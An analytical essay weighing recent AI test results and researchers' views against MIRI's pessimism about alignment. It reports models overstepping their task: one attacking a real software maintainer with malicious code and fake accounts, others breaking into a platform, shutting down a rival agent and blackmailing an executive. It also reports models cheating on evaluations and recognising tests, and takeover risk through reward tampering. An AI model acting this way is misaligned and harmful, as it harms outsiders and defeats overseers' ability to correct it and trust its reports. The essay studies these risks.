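Outsiders now have more direct evidence about AI models than MIRI's pivot. Researchers have run thousands of tests of how models behave when a rule prevents them from finishing a task. Anyone who knows the results doesn't need MIRI's change of strategy to learn how today's models behave. MIRI's leaders have also published their arguments at length, so a reader who can judge those arguments learns little more from the fact that the leaders acted on them.

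MIRI's pessimism is mainly about systems more capable than people, and nobody can test those yet. Its reasoning may correctly predict dangers that tests of today's models don't show.

### An attack on a real person

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and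 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have made a mistake. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The AISI researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program faked the internet's responses, so nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person.

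After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

MIRI's defenders say it always expected AI systems to understand human values without acting on them, and a model that labels an attack as harmful and carries it out anyway fits that description well. But the explicit order stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, more than many readers of MIRI's corrigibility research would have predicted, though three failures is still an alarming rate for such a plain instruction.

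The researchers also examined the reasons the model gave and listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use such files too. All the invalid arguments pointed toward the maintainer being simulated, the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and think training that rewards finished tasks probably caused it. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

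To see whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
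| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of 0%. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. Among the three OpenAI models, the attack rate rose with each release, from 0% to 7% to 32%.

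Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

### Better models or better test-takers?

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, though Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% would still mean about 30 attempted attacks in 10,000 such challenges. Another test shows a similar improvement. In a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 worked as an agent at a fictional company and tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its training and that several later models never attempted blackmail in that test.

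These results would be hard to explain if AI systems inevitably behaved worse as they became more capable. AISI also ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated, but stronger models weren't more likely to. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that AISI attributes the differences more to training than to capability. Developers can evidently make quick changes to how a model behaves in a familiar kind of test.

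The models may also have become better at recognizing tests. In AISI's 100 challenges, the possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of Anthropic's later models, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better aligned or had just recognized what the researchers were looking for.

Recognizing tests could in principle explain the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.1 recognized the test in 99.5% of runs and always behaved well in those. If it attacked in 60% of the remaining runs, which is Mythos 5's overall rate, its own overall rate would still be 0.3%. The rate would also be 0.3% if recognizing the test made no difference and the improvement were real. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a model can mention the possibility of a test without acting on it.

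Anthropic has raised the same concern about its own models. Its 2026 risk report said that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also cautioned that prior knowledge of the blackmail test could have influenced its later results.

A model can also look worse than it is when it thinks its environment is simulated. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet. AISI still recommends treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, but the target was a real person.

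Researchers could partly get around this problem by watching models at work instead of testing them. But AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### A low risk, for now

A search of past transcripts gives some reassurance that severe misconduct is uncommon. After four other incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. All four happened in tests from one outside partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

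Even so, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one of the experiments behind the change, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

METR reviewed that assessment in October. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. It thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training.

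METR's judgment is useful because it separates a model's ability to cause harm from its alignment, while a low risk rating combines them. A poorly aligned model can get a low rating because it is too weak to do much damage. If METR is right, people should expect the low rating not to last as models become more capable, unless alignment improves too.

### Two readings of the same results

MIRI's leaders see these incidents as early signs of the problem they have been describing. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that the systems end up with drives nobody asked for. He thinks a model that tries to escape from a laboratory today may or may not be worrying, because it isn't close to succeeding, but he worries about what such drives would do in a much smarter system. MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues,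 2025) says that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction.

Less pessimistic readers can point to the speed of the repairs. Anthropic's models went from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1, and this didn't require a new theory of intelligence. Faulty test environments also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained some of them better than misaligned goals did, though it later backed away from the letter. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking after 16 corrections.

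Both theories predict what has happened so far. The critics expect developers to keep finding faults and training them away as models improve. MIRI expects the same until a system is capable enough to defeat the next correction. A drop from 60% to 0.3% is about equally likely under either theory, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

A better test is whether good behavior carries over to situations that developers didn't train for. Anthropic announced its fix for blackmail in May 2026, and Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer in July. If Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 with that fix, the good behavior didn't carry over from office email to computer security. That counts in MIRI's favor, but only modestly, because a few months later Anthropic had models that also passed the security test.

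Even consistently good results would not show what happens once AI systems overtake people. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he expects a "phase shift" then. Today, a person can usually examine a model's work and see whether it cheated. Once people can't judge the work, training will reward whatever looks good to them, and tests will have the same weakness.

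### Other researchers' conclusions

The best figures on alignment researchers' views still come from the 2021 survey, which was done before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show how researchers interpret all this. In a much less rigorous poll in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI employee who goes by Roon asked whether models were more or less aligned than a year earlier. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, researchers sounded optimistic at the time. The optimism disappeared a few weeks later, when the public learned that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

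An informal poll can't show what alignment researchers as a group believe. But the speed of the change suggests that neither mood was well supported. The models were the same before and after the announcement, and one incident shouldn't have been enough to overturn a well-founded opinion.

Evan Hubinger's assessment has held up better. He wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* before the incidents of summer 2026, and he thought that most current models were fairly well aligned. He expected the hard part to come later, when people have to supervise systems whose work they can't check, and when training on long real-world tasks may favor systems that seek power. Mythos 5's misconduct occurred during a long, difficult task, and AISI suspects that the model's alignment training carried over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. This fits Hubinger's concern about long tasks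 better than his confidence in current models.

Some researchers have become more hopeful. David Dalrymple, who worked on mathematically verified safeguards for AI, put his probability of doom at 5% in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He is counting on well-aligned AI systems to recognize shared ideas of what is good and band together against dangerous systems, which seems hard to test in advance. His hope doesn't rest on a treaty of the kind MIRI wants, because he no longer considers global coordination on AI plausible. The interview took place before AISI's incident became public.

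### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's change of tone has attracted the most attention, because he disputed much of MIRI's reasoning in 2022. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though he speaks for himself. In a November 9 lecture, published in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them, any more than one person could stop the US military. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower in practice because they won't go that fast.

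His explanation starts with how companies train AI agents. Training rewards a high score, and a system trying to get one may cheat, hide the evidence or take control of whatever does the scoring. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this danger is no longer just theoretical. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation, but they weren't aiming to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome.

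thezvi, who agrees with much of the warning, thinks many people will doubt that such an incident could grow into something irreversible. The AI might get its reward and lose interest, or people might notice in time.

Christiano told Patel that two developments of the past two months had greatly changed his view of how quickly AI could advance. One was how well AI systems now do research in mathematics and computer science, and the other was METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in two months he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating, from 50% to about two-thirds. thezvi remarked that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described nearly the same dangers in 2016. So he seems to expect the same problem sooner, without having adopted MIRI's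 theory of why it is hard.

His estimates may have changed less than the headlines suggest. In September he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His September estimate already fit that description if the comparison is by ratio, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only 2.5 times 4%. He says he has no model behind any of these figures.

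The pause he wants also differs from MIRI's. He argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. Otherwise China could steal a powerful system during a rapid advance, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw the system going wrong. He also wants better governance and risk assessment first, so that developers can stop when it matters most. Companies could meet these conditions without solving alignment, so someone who thought alignment needed generations of research would be unlikely to settle for them. MIRI asks for a far longer halt.

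Still, Christiano's warning is about alignment as well as speed. His September statement cited the "continued difficulty of alignment". He told his lecture audience that the available fixes were promising but partial, and that developers who penalize cheating sometimes get models that cheat more cleverly. He told Patel that repairing faulty scoring will help for a few more generations of models, but he gives no current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. His own organization is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely, which is closer in spirit to MIRI's old research than to anything the AI companies do.

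How pessimistic this makes him about alignment depends on how the approaches are related. If there are four and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 76% if they succeed or fail independently, but only 30% if they all depend on the same assumption. His 50% estimate for the fastest path is far from MIRI's near-certainty. Going from 50% to 98% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49.

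Christiano's main hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. This is compatible with the hard hypothesis, since AI systems could supply far more than 10,000 researcher-years. His hope depends on people being able to trust the results. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to check AI, even though AI can disguise what it is doing.

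His warning therefore strongly supports MIRI's view that the world isn't ready for the speed of AI progress. It gives some support to the view that alignment is hard, which he already considered quite possible in 2022. It gives almost no support to MIRI's claim that building superintelligence with current methods would nearly always end in extinction.

### How independent are these voices?

Five people who each look out of a different window and report rain are more convincing than one person who tells four friends. The same applies to researchers who agree about AI. Suppose five researchers say alignment is very hard, and each opinion alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2. A standard approximation for overlapping evidence gives the number of independent opinions they are worth:

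effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here n is the number of people and c measures how much their errors overlap, from 0 for fully independent opinions to 1 for copies. With a 40% prior for the hard hypothesis, the result varies enormously:

| Overlap (c) | Effective number of opinions | Hard hypothesis afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 57% |

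The people who discuss MIRI's ideas are closely connected. Hubinger used to work at MIRI. Christiano collaborated with it and spent years arguing with its leaders. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Irving and Christiano together developed one of Irving's best-known proposals for supervising AI. They learned many of the same concepts and examples from one another, so an error in a shared concept could mislead all of them. My rough guess is that c is between 0.5 and 0.8 for this group, which would make five such opinions worth fewer than two independent ones.

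They also share recent evidence. METR's report on Anthropic led both Christiano and the AI Futures Project to shorten their forecasts, and thezvi wrote that many others were reconsidering theirs in response to it. If METR overestimated the speedup, all of them are wrong, so their shorter forecasts together count as little more than one piece of evidence about speed. AISI and Anthropic also shared findings with each other while analyzing the July incident, so their two reports are closer to one careful investigation than to two.

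People who share influences can still reach their own conclusions, though. Christiano knew MIRI's arguments well and rejected many of them, so his alarm counts for more than that of someone who accepted them from the start. Dalrymple's optimism deserves similar credit because he holds it despite long contact with people who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who has spent his career on neural networks, is further from MIRI than any of them, but his estimates of the risk vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as suggesting a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

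The test results depend the least on MIRI's beliefs. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of AISI's runs, and other researchers with access to the model can repeat the test. However, worries that MIRI helped to spread have probably influenced which kinds of misconduct researchers look for, and a search for misconduct will find more of it than ordinary use would.
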